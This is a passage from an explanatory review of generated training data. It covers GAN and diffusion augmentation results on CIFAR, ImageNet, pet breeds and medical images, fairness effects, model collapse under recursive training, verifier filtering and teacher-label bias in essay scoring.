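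GANs make an image in a single pass through the network, while diffusion models typically need tens or hundreds. This speed used to be GANs' main advantage. But in Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' comparison, Mean Flows, a one-step relative of diffusion models, was almost three times as fast as StyleGAN-XL and covered more of the real images. Speed also matters less for training data, because developers can generate it once and store it. At the measured speeds, EDM would take about 12 minutes on one GPU to double the CIFAR-10 training set, while StyleGAN-XL would take 3.

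## What GAN-generated data does to accuracy and bias

Generated images should help most when real ones are scarce, but a GAN trained on few images tends to make poor ones. Experiments since 2018 have found both gains and losses. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many real images the GAN was trained on and what the researchers compared the generated images with.

### Early gains and losses

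One of the first reported gains was in medical imaging. Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues (2018), in *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance*, trained a small network to sort CT images of 182 liver lesions into cysts, metastases (tumors that have spread from another organ) and hemangiomas (benign tumors of blood vessels). They split the lesions into three parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other two. Accuracy was 57% with the original images alone. Ordinary augmentation, which adds rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled copies of the real images, raised it to 78.6%, and further copies didn't help. The researchers then trained a separate GAN on each type of lesion. Adding 3,000 generated images to each part raised accuracy to 85.7%.

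The generated lesions looked realistic enough that two radiologists, shown real and generated ones in random order, told them apart only 62.5% and 58.6% of the time. But the GANs' images led to just 13 more lesions being classified correctly. The 85.7% is the best result from six amounts of generated data, and the researchers chose that amount using the same lesions they used to measure accuracy, which favors the GANs. All the scans came from one hospital, so the result doesn't show whether the gain would carry over to other scanners and patients.

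Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, found accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photos with 100 categories. They trained a GAN on 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 real photos, then trained a classifier on the same photos plus an equal number of generated ones ($m$ = 1). The table gives percent accuracy.

| Real photos | CIFAR-10, real only | CIFAR-10, with GAN images | CIFAR-100, real only | CIFAR-100, with GAN images |
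|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| 5,000 | 80.9 | 77.9 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10,000 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 45.5 |

The GAN images lowered accuracy unless the GAN had learned from photos that the classifier never received. On CIFAR-10, they did the most harm when real photos were scarcest, probably because the GAN was also at its worst then. With a GAN trained on all 50,000 photos, adding 50,000 generated images to 2,500 real ones gave higher accuracy than training on 5,000 real photos alone. Adding generated images to the full set of real photos brought no noticeable gain and slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100.

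How realistic GAN images look is a poor guide to how useful they are for training. In a test on CIFAR-100, five people compared images from the best GAN with images from a much smaller one, and judged the best GAN's image more realistic in 274 of 500 trials, hardly more than chance. Yet a classifier trained only on the best GAN's images recognized 45.0% of real photos, compared with 5.4% for one trained on the smaller GAN's images and 69.4% for one trained on real photos.

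Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, ran a similar test on ImageNet with BigGAN-deep, then one of the best GANs. When they replaced every training photo with a generated image of the same category, the classifier's accuracy on real photos fell from 73.1% to 42.7%. It recognized none of the real photos of hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas.

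They also kept the real photos and added 25%, 50% or 100% as many generated ones. The best result was a gain of about 0.2 points in top-5 accuracy, the share of photos whose correct category is among the classifier's five best guesses. Only images with little variety achieved this gain. BigGAN-deep makes cleaner but more similar images when its random inputs come from a narrower range. A classifier trained only on the least varied images had an accuracy of 5.1%, but adding them to the real photos helped more than adding varied ones, perhaps because the real photos already supplied the variety and the extra images mainly had to be correct.

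A generator's usual scores don't predict these effects. VQ-VAE-2, which isn't a GAN, had a much worse FID than BigGAN-deep (38.1 against 11.8), but a classifier trained only on VQ-VAE-2 images reached 54.8% accuracy. Ravuri and Vinyals found that adding those images to the real photos lowered accuracy. Developers therefore have to train a classifier with generated images to find out whether they help.

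### Comparison with ordinary augmentation

Ordinary augmentation, here random flips and small shifts, takes almost no compute, so a generator is worth training only if it improves accuracy further. Zheng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with EDM, a diffusion model, and two GANs: cDCGAN, a simple early design, and StyleGAN2-ADA, Karras and colleagues' GAN for small datasets. The table shows percent accuracy for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with up to 20 generated images per real one.

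| Generator | Ordinary augmentation | $m$ = 0 | $m$ = 2 | $m$ = 6 | $m$ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDCGAN | No | 82.9 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| cDCGAN | Yes | 94.7 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | No | 82.9 | 90.9 | 92.3 | 91.6 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | Yes | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 94.3 |
| EDM | No | 82.9 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| EDM | Yes | 94.7 | 96.1 | 96.9 | 97.7 |

Without ordinary augmentation, both GANs improved accuracy, by up to 5.7 and 9.4 points. But flips and shifts alone raised it by 11.8 points, more than GAN images did in any quantity. When the classifier was already trained with flips and shifts, adding cDCGAN's images lowered accuracy. Adding StyleGAN2-ADA's images made almost no difference until there were so many that accuracy fell slightly. A researcher who left out ordinary augmentation would therefore have wrongly concluded that GAN data works well.

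Only the diffusion model, EDM, still helped at $m$ = 20. It raised accuracy by 3 points from 94.7%, removing more than half of the remaining errors. EDM was trained on the same 50,000 photos as the GANs, so its advantage came from reproducing them better, not from extra data.

Kua and Song made the comparison stricter by training the generators only on the classifier's own training images. They tested a variational autoencoder (VAE), which makes blurry images in a single pass, two diffusion-type models (DDPM and VP-SDE), and flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The classifiers were ResNet-18 and three newer designs, ViT, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-V2, all trained from scratch. For ordinary augmentation, they altered real images to make a fixed set as large as the generated one. They also trained every classifier with the usual random flips and shifts where these suited the dataset.

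The experiment was repeated with different shares of the real data, so the results also show how generated images compare with new real ones. The table starts from a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training photos, about 9,000, and shows the effect of doubling the number of images in three ways. VP-SDE was the best of the four generators here for every classifier.

| Classifier | 9,000 real photos | Plus 9,000 altered copies | Plus 9,000 VP-SDE images | Plus 9,000 new real photos |
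|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.2 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 90.2 |
| ViT | 69.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Swin-T | 68.6 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 77.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

For ConvNeXt-V2, the generated images were as useful as new photos. For ResNet-18, they added 2.1 points, compared with 6.0 for new photos, and altered copies did better than diffusion images or no added data. The three newer designs have fewer built-in assumptions about images or need more data for other reasons, so they had a lot to gain from any added variation, while ResNet-18 was already the most accurate.

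With all the real photos, the pattern was similar. At $m$ = 1, the diffusion and flow models raised the newer classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 to 4.4 points, but the VAE's blurry images did not improve it. All four generators lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points, while the altered copies raised it by 0.3.

The largest gain in the study was on CIFAR-100, where VP-SDE images at $m$ = 8 raised ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy from 41.9% to 66.4%. This comparison overstates the benefit of the generated images, because each classifier trained for a fixed number of passes through its data. At $m$ = 8, the classifier took nine times as many training steps as the one trained only on real photos. Kua and Song found that altered copies of the real photos, with the same number of steps, reached most of the largest gains. They didn't test any GANs, but the result matters for GANs too, since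 the early studies that reported gains rarely separated the effect of new images from that of longer training.

On five of the six datasets, generators helped less when a classifier could detect a larger difference between their images and real ones. The exception was Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, where all four generators were about equally close to the real images and hardly changed accuracy.

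### Adding images of rare classes

To find out whether generated images correct sampling bias, researchers have to add images of the underrepresented classes and measure accuracy on those classes separately, rather than rely on average accuracy.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, did this with photos of 37 cat and dog breeds. They kept about 155 training photos for each of 29 breeds, cut five cat breeds to 50 photos, and cut three more (Abyssinian, Bengal and Birman) to 20. They then added 500 images to each of the eight rare breeds, so $m$ was 10 or 25 for those breeds. The images came from one of four sources:

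- altered copies of the real photos (rotated, flipped, recolored or blurred)
- FastGAN, a GAN designed for small datasets, which they trained separately on each breed
- Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already learned from a huge collection of web images and which they fine-tuned on each breed
- an equal mix of FastGAN and Stable Diffusion images

Gupta and Brown trained a ResNet-50 classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, three times in each condition with different random seeds, and tested it on real photos in the original proportions. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between common and rare breeds, in percentage points, with its standard deviation over the three runs.

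| Added images | Accuracy on rare breeds | Accuracy on common breeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 93.8 | 12.8 ± 0.5 |
| Altered copies | 79.1 | 93.9 | 14.8 ± 2.3 |
| FastGAN | 77.8 | 93.3 | 15.4 ± 0.8 |
| Stable Diffusion | 82.7 | 93.8 | 11.1 ± 1.4 |
| FastGAN and Stable Diffusion | 80.7 | 93.7 | 12.9 ± 0.6 |

FastGAN widened the gap by 2.6 points, and a difference that large would be unlikely if its images had no effect (p = 0.013). In one run, accuracy on Birman cats fell from 47.5% to 30.0%, or about 7 fewer correct classifications on some 40 test photos. Stable Diffusion narrowed the gap by 1.7 points, but with only three runs this could easily be chance (p = 0.354).

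Gupta and Brown attribute the harm to mode collapse. They compared generated and real images using the classifier's internal features. For breeds with 20 photos, the FastGAN images formed two or three tight clusters away from the real photos. The average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one was 14.7 for FastGAN and 8.9 for Stable Diffusion. The pattern was weaker for breeds with 50 photos, so they suggest that GAN images become harmful when the number of photos per class falls below a threshold somewhere between 20 and 50.

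This threshold rests on two sample sizes, which were tested on different breeds, and Gupta and Brown call it a hypothesis. Both sizes are also below the roughly 100 images FastGAN was designed for. A different GAN, or one trained on all 37 breeds together, might have done better.

It's also uncertain how much of the harm is specific to GANs. Altered copies widened the gap by 2.0 points, nearly as much as FastGAN did, though the size of the effect varied more between runs. Gupta and Brown compared each method with the classifier trained without added images, but not with the other methods. Both methods may have widened the gap because they added so many images. With 500 extra images each, the rare breeds had 520 or 550 training images, more than three times as many as the common breeds, which reversed the imbalance. Gupta and Brown didn't try adding fewer images.

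For the rarest breeds, 96% of the training images were also generated, while nearly all the images of common breeds were real photos. A classifier can then learn to identify Birmans by a generator's typical blur, which real photos of Birmans don't have. The blur is a misleading cue like the grass under the cows, but the generated images introduce it. Nobody tested this explanation, but it would account for the loss. If it is right, adding some generated images of the common breeds too might help.

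Stable Diffusion's result isn't a clean comparison of diffusion models with GANs either, because its pretraining images very probably included many photos of these breeds, whereas FastGAN had only 20 or 50. The altered copies and the Stable Diffusion images moved the gap in opposite directions, but their average FID scores were similar, at 94.0 and 95.9, so FID doesn't explain the difference in usefulness. FID is also unreliable with so few real photos per breed.

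Shmelkov and colleagues, Ravuri and Vinyals, and Zheng and colleagues had all measured losses in accuracy from GAN data before Gupta and Brown described the harm as a new finding. Gupta and Brown's experiment adds evidence that the losses can fall on the classes the images were supposed to help.

Kua and Song's tests on the skin images in DermaMNIST, where the rarest class has only 72 training images, show how much the result depends on the classifier. These are the accuracies at $m$ = 8, with the added images balanced across the classes:

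| Classifier | Real only | Altered copies | VAE | DDPM | VP-SDE | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 77.2 | 82.8 | 81.5 |
| ViT | 77.6 | 78.4 | 78.0 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| Swin-T | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 69.3 | 72.8 | 72.3 |

VP-SDE images raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 4.5 points but lowered the accuracy of the other three classifiers. DDPM images lowered the accuracy of all four. Only the altered copies helped every classifier, but two of them gained less than a point, which is within the variation between runs. The altered copies changed the class proportions in the same way as the generated images, so the new proportions alone can't explain the losses.

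A classifier that always named the largest class would score 67% on this test set, so the averages can't show whether balancing the classes achieved its main purpose of making rare skin conditions easier to recognize. The test images also come from the same collection as the training images, so, as with the liver lesions, the results are weak evidence of how well the classifier would work for patients elsewhere.

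### Balancing groups of people

The same mechanism affects face images, where the rare group may be women or people with darker skin. Suppose a collection is 80% men and 20% women, and a GAN trained on it produces 90% men because it partly drops the rarer group. Adding one generated image per real photo then worsens the imbalance, lowering the share of women to 15%.

In *Imperfect ImaGANation* (2020), Jain and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration in GANs trained on portraits of engineering professors, mostly of men and mostly of white people. The GANs generated faces from the minority groups less often than those faces appeared in the real data, and at lower quality. When turning people in existing photos into "engineering professors", photo-editing GANs lightened the skin of non-white people and gave women more masculine features.

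Developers can avoid the shift in proportions by generating images of a particular group. In the example above, they would need 60 generated women per 100 real photos to match the number of men. Three quarters of the women in the training data would then be generated and all the men real, which could create the same misleading cue as with the cat breeds. The generator would also have learned women's faces from a quarter as many photos as men's.

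Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky tried to avoid such cues in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2021). They used a GAN trained on celebrity photos to make pairs of faces by changing its random input slightly. Both faces in a pair had the trait the classifier should recognize, such as glasses, but one looked male and the other female. Since both came from the GAN, its artifacts couldn't reveal gender. They reported fairer classifiers on several measures. The method needs a GAN that can already produce both versions of a face convincingly, which is least likely for groups with the fewest photos.

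The cat breeds are the clearest test here of what happens to a rare class when a GAN has very little data. The size of the effect could differ for human faces, but the causes Gupta and Brown point to, too few examples and a collapse in variety, don't depend on the subject of the photos.

### Finding real images instead of generating them

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, tested whether a pretrained generator's images are better training data than the real images it learned from. They fine-tuned a CLIP model for a task on either images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated or real images from LAION-2B, the two billion image-text pairs that Stable Diffusion learned from. They found the real images by searching for captions that contained a category name, such as "Airbus A320", or for pairs whose CLIP embeddings were close to it. They removed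 images that matched the test photos and kept the 30% of images, real or generated, that best fitted their category name.

The largest gains were in recognizing aircraft models. Geng and colleagues measured them by training a simple classifier on the fine-tuned model's features, using the benchmark's own training photos. Accuracy was 64.9% before fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images, and 82.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved ones. Fine-tuning needed 500,000 generated images to match the accuracy of about 72% it reached with 15,000 retrieved ones. The model fine-tuned on those 500,000 generated images was still worse at recognizing aircraft from their names alone, with 28.9% accuracy against 39.5% for the model fine-tuned on the 15,000 retrieved images.

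Retrieved images matched or outperformed generated ones on all five tasks. Generated images sometimes lowered the accuracy of recognition by name, including on ImageNet photos, cars and flowers. Accuracy fell when Geng and colleagues added generated aircraft to the 139,000 retrieved photos, so the generated images had nothing useful that the real ones lacked.

Wrong details in the generated images were part of the problem. A real A320 has one engine on each wing, but many generated ones didn't. To separate such errors from blur and other artifacts, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photos and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which keeps the scene but adds the generator's artifacts. On aircraft, training on even weakly treated photos lowered accuracy. But photos treated at half strength, which still showed the right engines, gave clearly better results than fully generated images.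 Both artifacts and wrong details therefore lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, where the categories differ more, artifacts mattered much less.

Retrieval only works if suitable images exist and developers can get them. Geng and colleagues cite a study in which images generated by Stable Diffusion, after it was adapted with real medical images, were better training data than medical images retrieved from LAION. When hospitals can't share scans, as is often the case, a generator trained inside one hospital may be the only way to pass on some of the information, although it could reveal patients' scans if it memorizes its training images.

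Gupta and Brown didn't include retrieved photos in their comparison. For common pets, photos from a web search would probably have narrowed the gap at least as much as Stable Diffusion's images did, since thousands of labelled photos of Bengal cats are online.

### Large models and the remaining role of adversarial training

None of these experiments measured the effect of GAN-generated data on a large model. Frid-Adar and colleagues' network has 1.3 million parameters, and the other studies mostly used classifiers with tens of millions. Geng and colleagues' CLIP model comes closest because it was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, but its image encoder has fewer than 100 million parameters, and the generated images came from a diffusion model. For language models, the closest counterpart is rewriting web pages with another language model, which doesn't involve a GAN either.

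The small experiments give some reason to doubt that GAN images would help a large vision model much. The model has already learned from far more real images than a GAN trained on a small dataset, and its developers can usually search for more real ones. A GAN might still be useful in fine-tuning for a subject with few public images, such as a rare disease, but it would have to outperform a diffusion model pretrained on outside images.

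Discriminators may stay in use longer than complete GANs. Kua and Song cite a 2025 paper by An and colleagues, *Generative Data Augmentation via Diffusion Distillation, Adversarial Alignment, and Importance Reweighting*, in which images from diffusion models raised classifier accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Distillation trains a fast generator to imitate a slow diffusion model. Adversarial alignment uses a discriminator to push the generator's images closer to real ones. Reweighting makes some generated images count more than others in the classifier's training.

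A discriminator can also supply such weights. Rearranging the formula for the best possible discriminator gives

$$\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_G(x)},$$

which is the factor by which the generator makes an image too rarely or too often. In the example where rural kitchens are 20% of the real photos and 5% of the generated ones, each generated rural kitchen gets a weight of 4. Together they then count for 20% of the generated data, as they should.

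The weights can't restore a kind of image that the generator never makes, and a few images with large weights are a poor substitute for many different ones. The weights also depend on a discriminator that hasn't memorized its training photos, which is hard to get from a small dataset. Even perfect weights only make the generated images match the proportions of the real collection, so if that collection has too few rural kitchens, developers still have to decide how many there should be.

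## Training repeatedly on generated data

In the GAN experiments so far, a generator trained on real images, and a classifier then trained once on the generator's output. The process can also repeat, with each new generator training on the previous one's output. Some developers do this deliberately, and others do it unknowingly because they collect training data from the web, which contains generated pictures and text. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) shows that LAION-5B, a large public set of captioned web images, includes pictures made by StyleGAN and other older generators. Researchers call each round of training a generation, and they call the loss of variety and accuracy over many rounds model collapse.

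### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 1% of the photos in a collection show rural kitchens, and a generator reproduces the collection's proportions perfectly. Someone draws 100 images from it and trains the next generator on those alone. The chance that none of them shows a rural kitchen is

$$(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If the generated data contains no rural kitchens, the next generator has none to learn from, so neither it nor any later one makes them. If one or two do appear, the next draw could still contain none. The chance that the category is gone is 53% after two generations and about 73% after five.

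Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the shares drift at random until one category fills the whole dataset, after which no later draw can change them. A category's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, so rural kitchens, which started at 1%, have a 99% chance of vanishing. Larger samples only delay the loss. In 10,000 images a 1% category is practically certain to appear, but a category with a share of 1 in 10,000 now has the 37% chance of being missed.

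Real generators, unlike this one, add two more kinds of error. The network may be unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data from two, and training may not find the best fit. The next generation learns these errors as if they were data and adds its own. A GAN with mode collapse can also lose in one generation variety that random sampling would take many generations to remove.

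### The first demonstrations

Both groups first posted their results in 2023. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on encyclopedia text, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. The model then read each 64-token passage of the training set and wrote the next 64 tokens, and the next model was trained on these continuations. After several generations the loss was "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", presumably added to the 34. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

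Some of the damage probably came from generating the text with beam search, which favors the most probable continuations and so removes variety before the next model is trained.

Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 face photos, then trained each new StyleGAN2 only on faces produced by earlier ones. Within five generations, FID rose and both precision and recall fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first generator's images became more obvious each time.

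Repeating the experiment with a narrower range of random inputs raised precision, but recall fell even faster. This version is closer to practice because developers usually prefer the cleaner images it produces. Anyone checking only image quality would have missed the loss of variety. A diffusion model trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly. Its digits were illegible by the tenth generation with ordinary sampling. Narrower sampling kept them legible, but the model then produced almost only one version of each digit.

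### Adding to the data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that generated data doesn't usually replace older data, since old web pages stay online when new ones appear. They compared replacing old data and accumulating it, where each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models generated.

They worked out both cases for linear regression. With $d$ inputs, $T$ examples per generation and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error after $n$ generations is

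$$\text{replacing: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n, \qquad \text{accumulating: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right).$$

The newest batch is $1/n$ of the accumulated data, so its random error is scaled by $1/n$ in the fit and adds a term proportional to $1/n^2$ to the squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's and includes a third case, in which the dataset grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output.

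| Generation | Replacing | Growing, all generated | Accumulating with the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Keeping the original data limits how much the error grows, but the error never drops below that of the first model, which trained on real data alone. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to many other statistical models.

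Neural networks mostly followed the same pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Replacing the earlier data with generated data raised the loss with each generation, while adding generated data to it left the loss equal or lower. The performance of a diffusion model of molecule shapes held steady over eight generations of accumulation. A variational autoencoder trained on celebrity photos got worse, but slowly. Its faces still differed in the main ways, such as gender, but it apparently stopped producing glasses and other accessories.

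GANs may behave more like the autoencoder than the language models. In another experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on all the real faces plus a growing pool of faces generated by earlier generations. FID still rose and recall still fell, though more slowly than without the real photos. Variety can also shrink in text. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) reports that when a growing dataset received no fresh human text, or only 1%, the average difference between generated texts fell by about 36%. Researchers who track only the loss may not notice this drop in variety.

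### When more data stops helping

A bounded error isn't much comfort to a developer who expects a larger dataset to give a better model. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied what happens when the dataset keeps growing but a fixed share $p$ of it is generated. For linear regression with $n$ examples in total, they find

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2,$$

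where $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the answers that the generated data implies and the right ones. The fit settles a fraction $p$ of the way from the right answers to the generated ones, and squaring that offset gives the second term. Like the bathroom scale's two kilos, it doesn't shrink with more data.

When $d = 100$, $\sigma^2 = 1$, $c^2 = 1$ and a tenth of the data is generated, the error is about 0.02 with 10,000 examples and 0.0101 with a million. Using only the 900,000 real examples in the larger set would give an error of 0.00011, so including the generated data makes it about 90 times as large.

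Dohmatob and colleagues stress that even 1% of generated data can cause collapse. By their formula, however, 1% produces an error floor of a ten-thousandth of $c^2$. In the same example, a dataset needs about a million examples before the floor is as large as the ordinary error. "Collapse" is a strong word for an effect this small. The floor is even lower if the generator is good.

The two results don't contradict each other, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared each model with one trained on the original data, while Dohmatob and colleagues compared it with one that receives ever more real data. *Position* (2025), a paper on what researchers mean by model collapse, argues that keeping a fixed share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to prevent runaway error. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works for one standard way of fitting models under common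 assumptions, even as the real share shrinks towards zero. It also constructs cases in which accumulation fails and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

Dohmatob and colleagues' evidence from neural networks is weaker than their theory. Error on handwritten digits leveled off when part of the training data was synthetic. For a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on children's stories, generated text only slowed the improvement, though they expect a plateau at larger scale. When they trained on generated stories alone, deeper models did better than shallower ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion, so using a larger model does not prevent the harm from generated data.

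They also tried giving the generated data less weight, and the best weight was close to zero when there was plenty of real data. This agrees with the GAN experiments, in which generated images helped least when real ones were plentiful.

### Filtering by a verifier

Developers usually filter generated data before training on it, using people, a stronger model or an automatic check. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which the accepted subset was much better training data than unfiltered output, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset.

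In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained a variational autoencoder on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, the model generated new digits, a verifier (a discriminator like the one in a GAN) kept the 10% that looked most real, and the model was retrained on those. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the model's FID (lower is better) improved quickly and then levelled off. Its best score was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for an autoencoder trained directly on the 60,000 digits. Without filtering, the images degraded badly.

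The improvement came from the verifier's training set of 60,000 real digits, which the generator never received. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline. A verifier can therefore pass on information from data that the generator can't use directly. The filter in the news summary test also drew on outside data, because it scored each summary by its overlap with a human-written one. Filtering improved a small language model in that test, while unfiltered retraining didn't.

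Their theory for linear regression predicts that the first rounds usually help, because filtering removes random error. Each round also pulls the model towards the verifier's beliefs, where it eventually settles. Suppose a plant species grows 100 cm tall on average, a model estimates 110, and the verifier's beliefs center on 97. If each round closes 30% of the gap to the verifier, the estimates run 106.1, 103.4, 101.5, 100.1, 99.2 and 98.5, and approach 97. The estimate is almost exactly right after four rounds and then gets worse, although it still settles closer to the true height than it started.

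A verifier that relies on a narrow sample of real data does more harm. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a hospital that checks generated scans against its own patients. The check favors scans that resemble those patients and rejects realistic scans of conditions the hospital rarely treats. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this selection shrinks variety towards zero even when all the old data stays in the training set.

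A small calculation shows how quickly filtering can reduce variance. Measurements follow a bell curve, and each round adds a generated batch as large as the original one. Without filtering, the accumulated data keeps almost all of its variance; with 100 examples per round, the long-run average is 98%. If the verifier keeps only the half of the generated examples closest to the average, those examples have 14% of the full batch's variance. After nine rounds, the accumulated data has about 15% of its original variance, even though every accepted example is realistic.

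### Bias from a teacher model

Generated labels can distort data in a single round. In distillation, a small student model learns from a larger teacher model's answers. This often works well because the teacher smooths out random mistakes in human labels. According to *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), this is why a student can sometimes outperform one trained on the original labels. But, as with rewritten captions, systematic error may replace the random noise.

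North and Ormerod (2025), in *Cyborg Data*, tested this on essays by American students, which human graders had scored from 1 to 6. They fine-tuned a teacher, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 10% of the 15,594 training essays and had it score the rest. They then trained a small student model, ELECTRA, on all the essays and measured its agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.658 when the student trained on only the human-scored 10%, 0.809 when the teacher's scores were added, and 0.813 when it trained on human scores for every essay. It reached 0.826 with half human and half machine scores, so the teacher may have removed some noise.

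However, the teacher graded more strictly than the humans. The table shows the average score in the training data for several groups of students.

| Students | All human scores | 80% machine scores | 90% machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 3.40 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| English learners | 2.72 | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| No disability | 3.48 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| With a disability | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.82 |
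| Not economically disadvantaged | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.58 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 3.05 | 2.96 | 2.99 |
| White | 3.45 | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| Black | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 3.18 | 2.96 | 2.99 |

North and Ormerod report that scores fell for every group and fell further with more machine scoring, but their averages are less consistent. With 90% machine scores, averages were lower than with human scores for 13 of the 14 groups they list, but slightly higher for English learners. They also report a stronger bias against groups that tend to get lower grades. With 80% machine scores, the averages mostly support this, by a few hundredths of a point. With 90%, most of the gaps in the table narrowed. Average scores fell most for American Indian students in both cases, but the training set has only 68 of their essays.

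One cause is the loss of rare cases, as with the rural kitchens. Top scores are rare, and a teacher model trained on few essays gave even fewer of them. A score of 6 made up 2.3% of the training data when the teacher was trained on a tenth of the essays, and 3.5% when it was trained on nine tenths.

The stricter labels didn't always lead to a stricter student. A second student, ModernBERT, graded the test essays more generously after training on machine scores than after training on the human-scored tenth alone. North and Ormerod didn't break down the students' own grades by group, so the study shows bias in the labels but not how much of it reached the finished models.

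Other work suggests that students can make a teacher's errors worse. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) cites a study of image classifiers in which distillation raised average accuracy but increased errors on difficult classes. It also proves that a student that only copies its teacher can fall short of the best student of its type by a fixed amount, even if the teacher is better than any such student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that distillation may increase a student's reliance on misleading cues, and that a larger teacher doesn't reduce this.

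### Keeping rare cases in the data

The most reliable protection is to keep the original data and add fresh real data in every generation. When Alemohammad and colleagues did this, quality settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and generated data, not on the quality of the first model. In their simulations with Gaussian data, a modest amount of generated data even raised the effective sample size when real data was scarce. The tolerable ratio of generated to real data fell as the amount of real data grew, and when the generator favored typical samples. Sampling from the generator's full range therefore helps limit collapse, although some of the images will look worse.

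Developers also need to draw enough samples to include rare categories. To have a 99% chance of including at least one example of a category with share $q$, they need about $4.6/q$ samples, or 460 for a 1% category. A single example is too few to learn from, so the practical number is much higher.

Filters need separate quotas for each category. Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of each digit instead of the best 10% overall, because the digits that were easiest to generate would otherwise have crowded out the rest. Quotas help only with predefined categories. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) addresses variety within a category by selecting generated images that increase the entropy of the training set, a measure of how spread out it is, and reports less collapse in diffusion models. If no single organization has representative data, several can build a shared reference for filtering.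 Qiao and colleagues did this without exchanging raw data, and the shared reference slowed the loss of variety compared with filtering against each organization's own examples.

For teacher labels, the equivalent check is to have people label a sample from every group and compare their average scores with the teacher's before training the student. North and Ormerod suggest adjusting the student so that its average score matches the human average. A single adjustment would correct for a teacher that scores every group too low by the same amount, but it would not remove differences in the teacher's error between groups.
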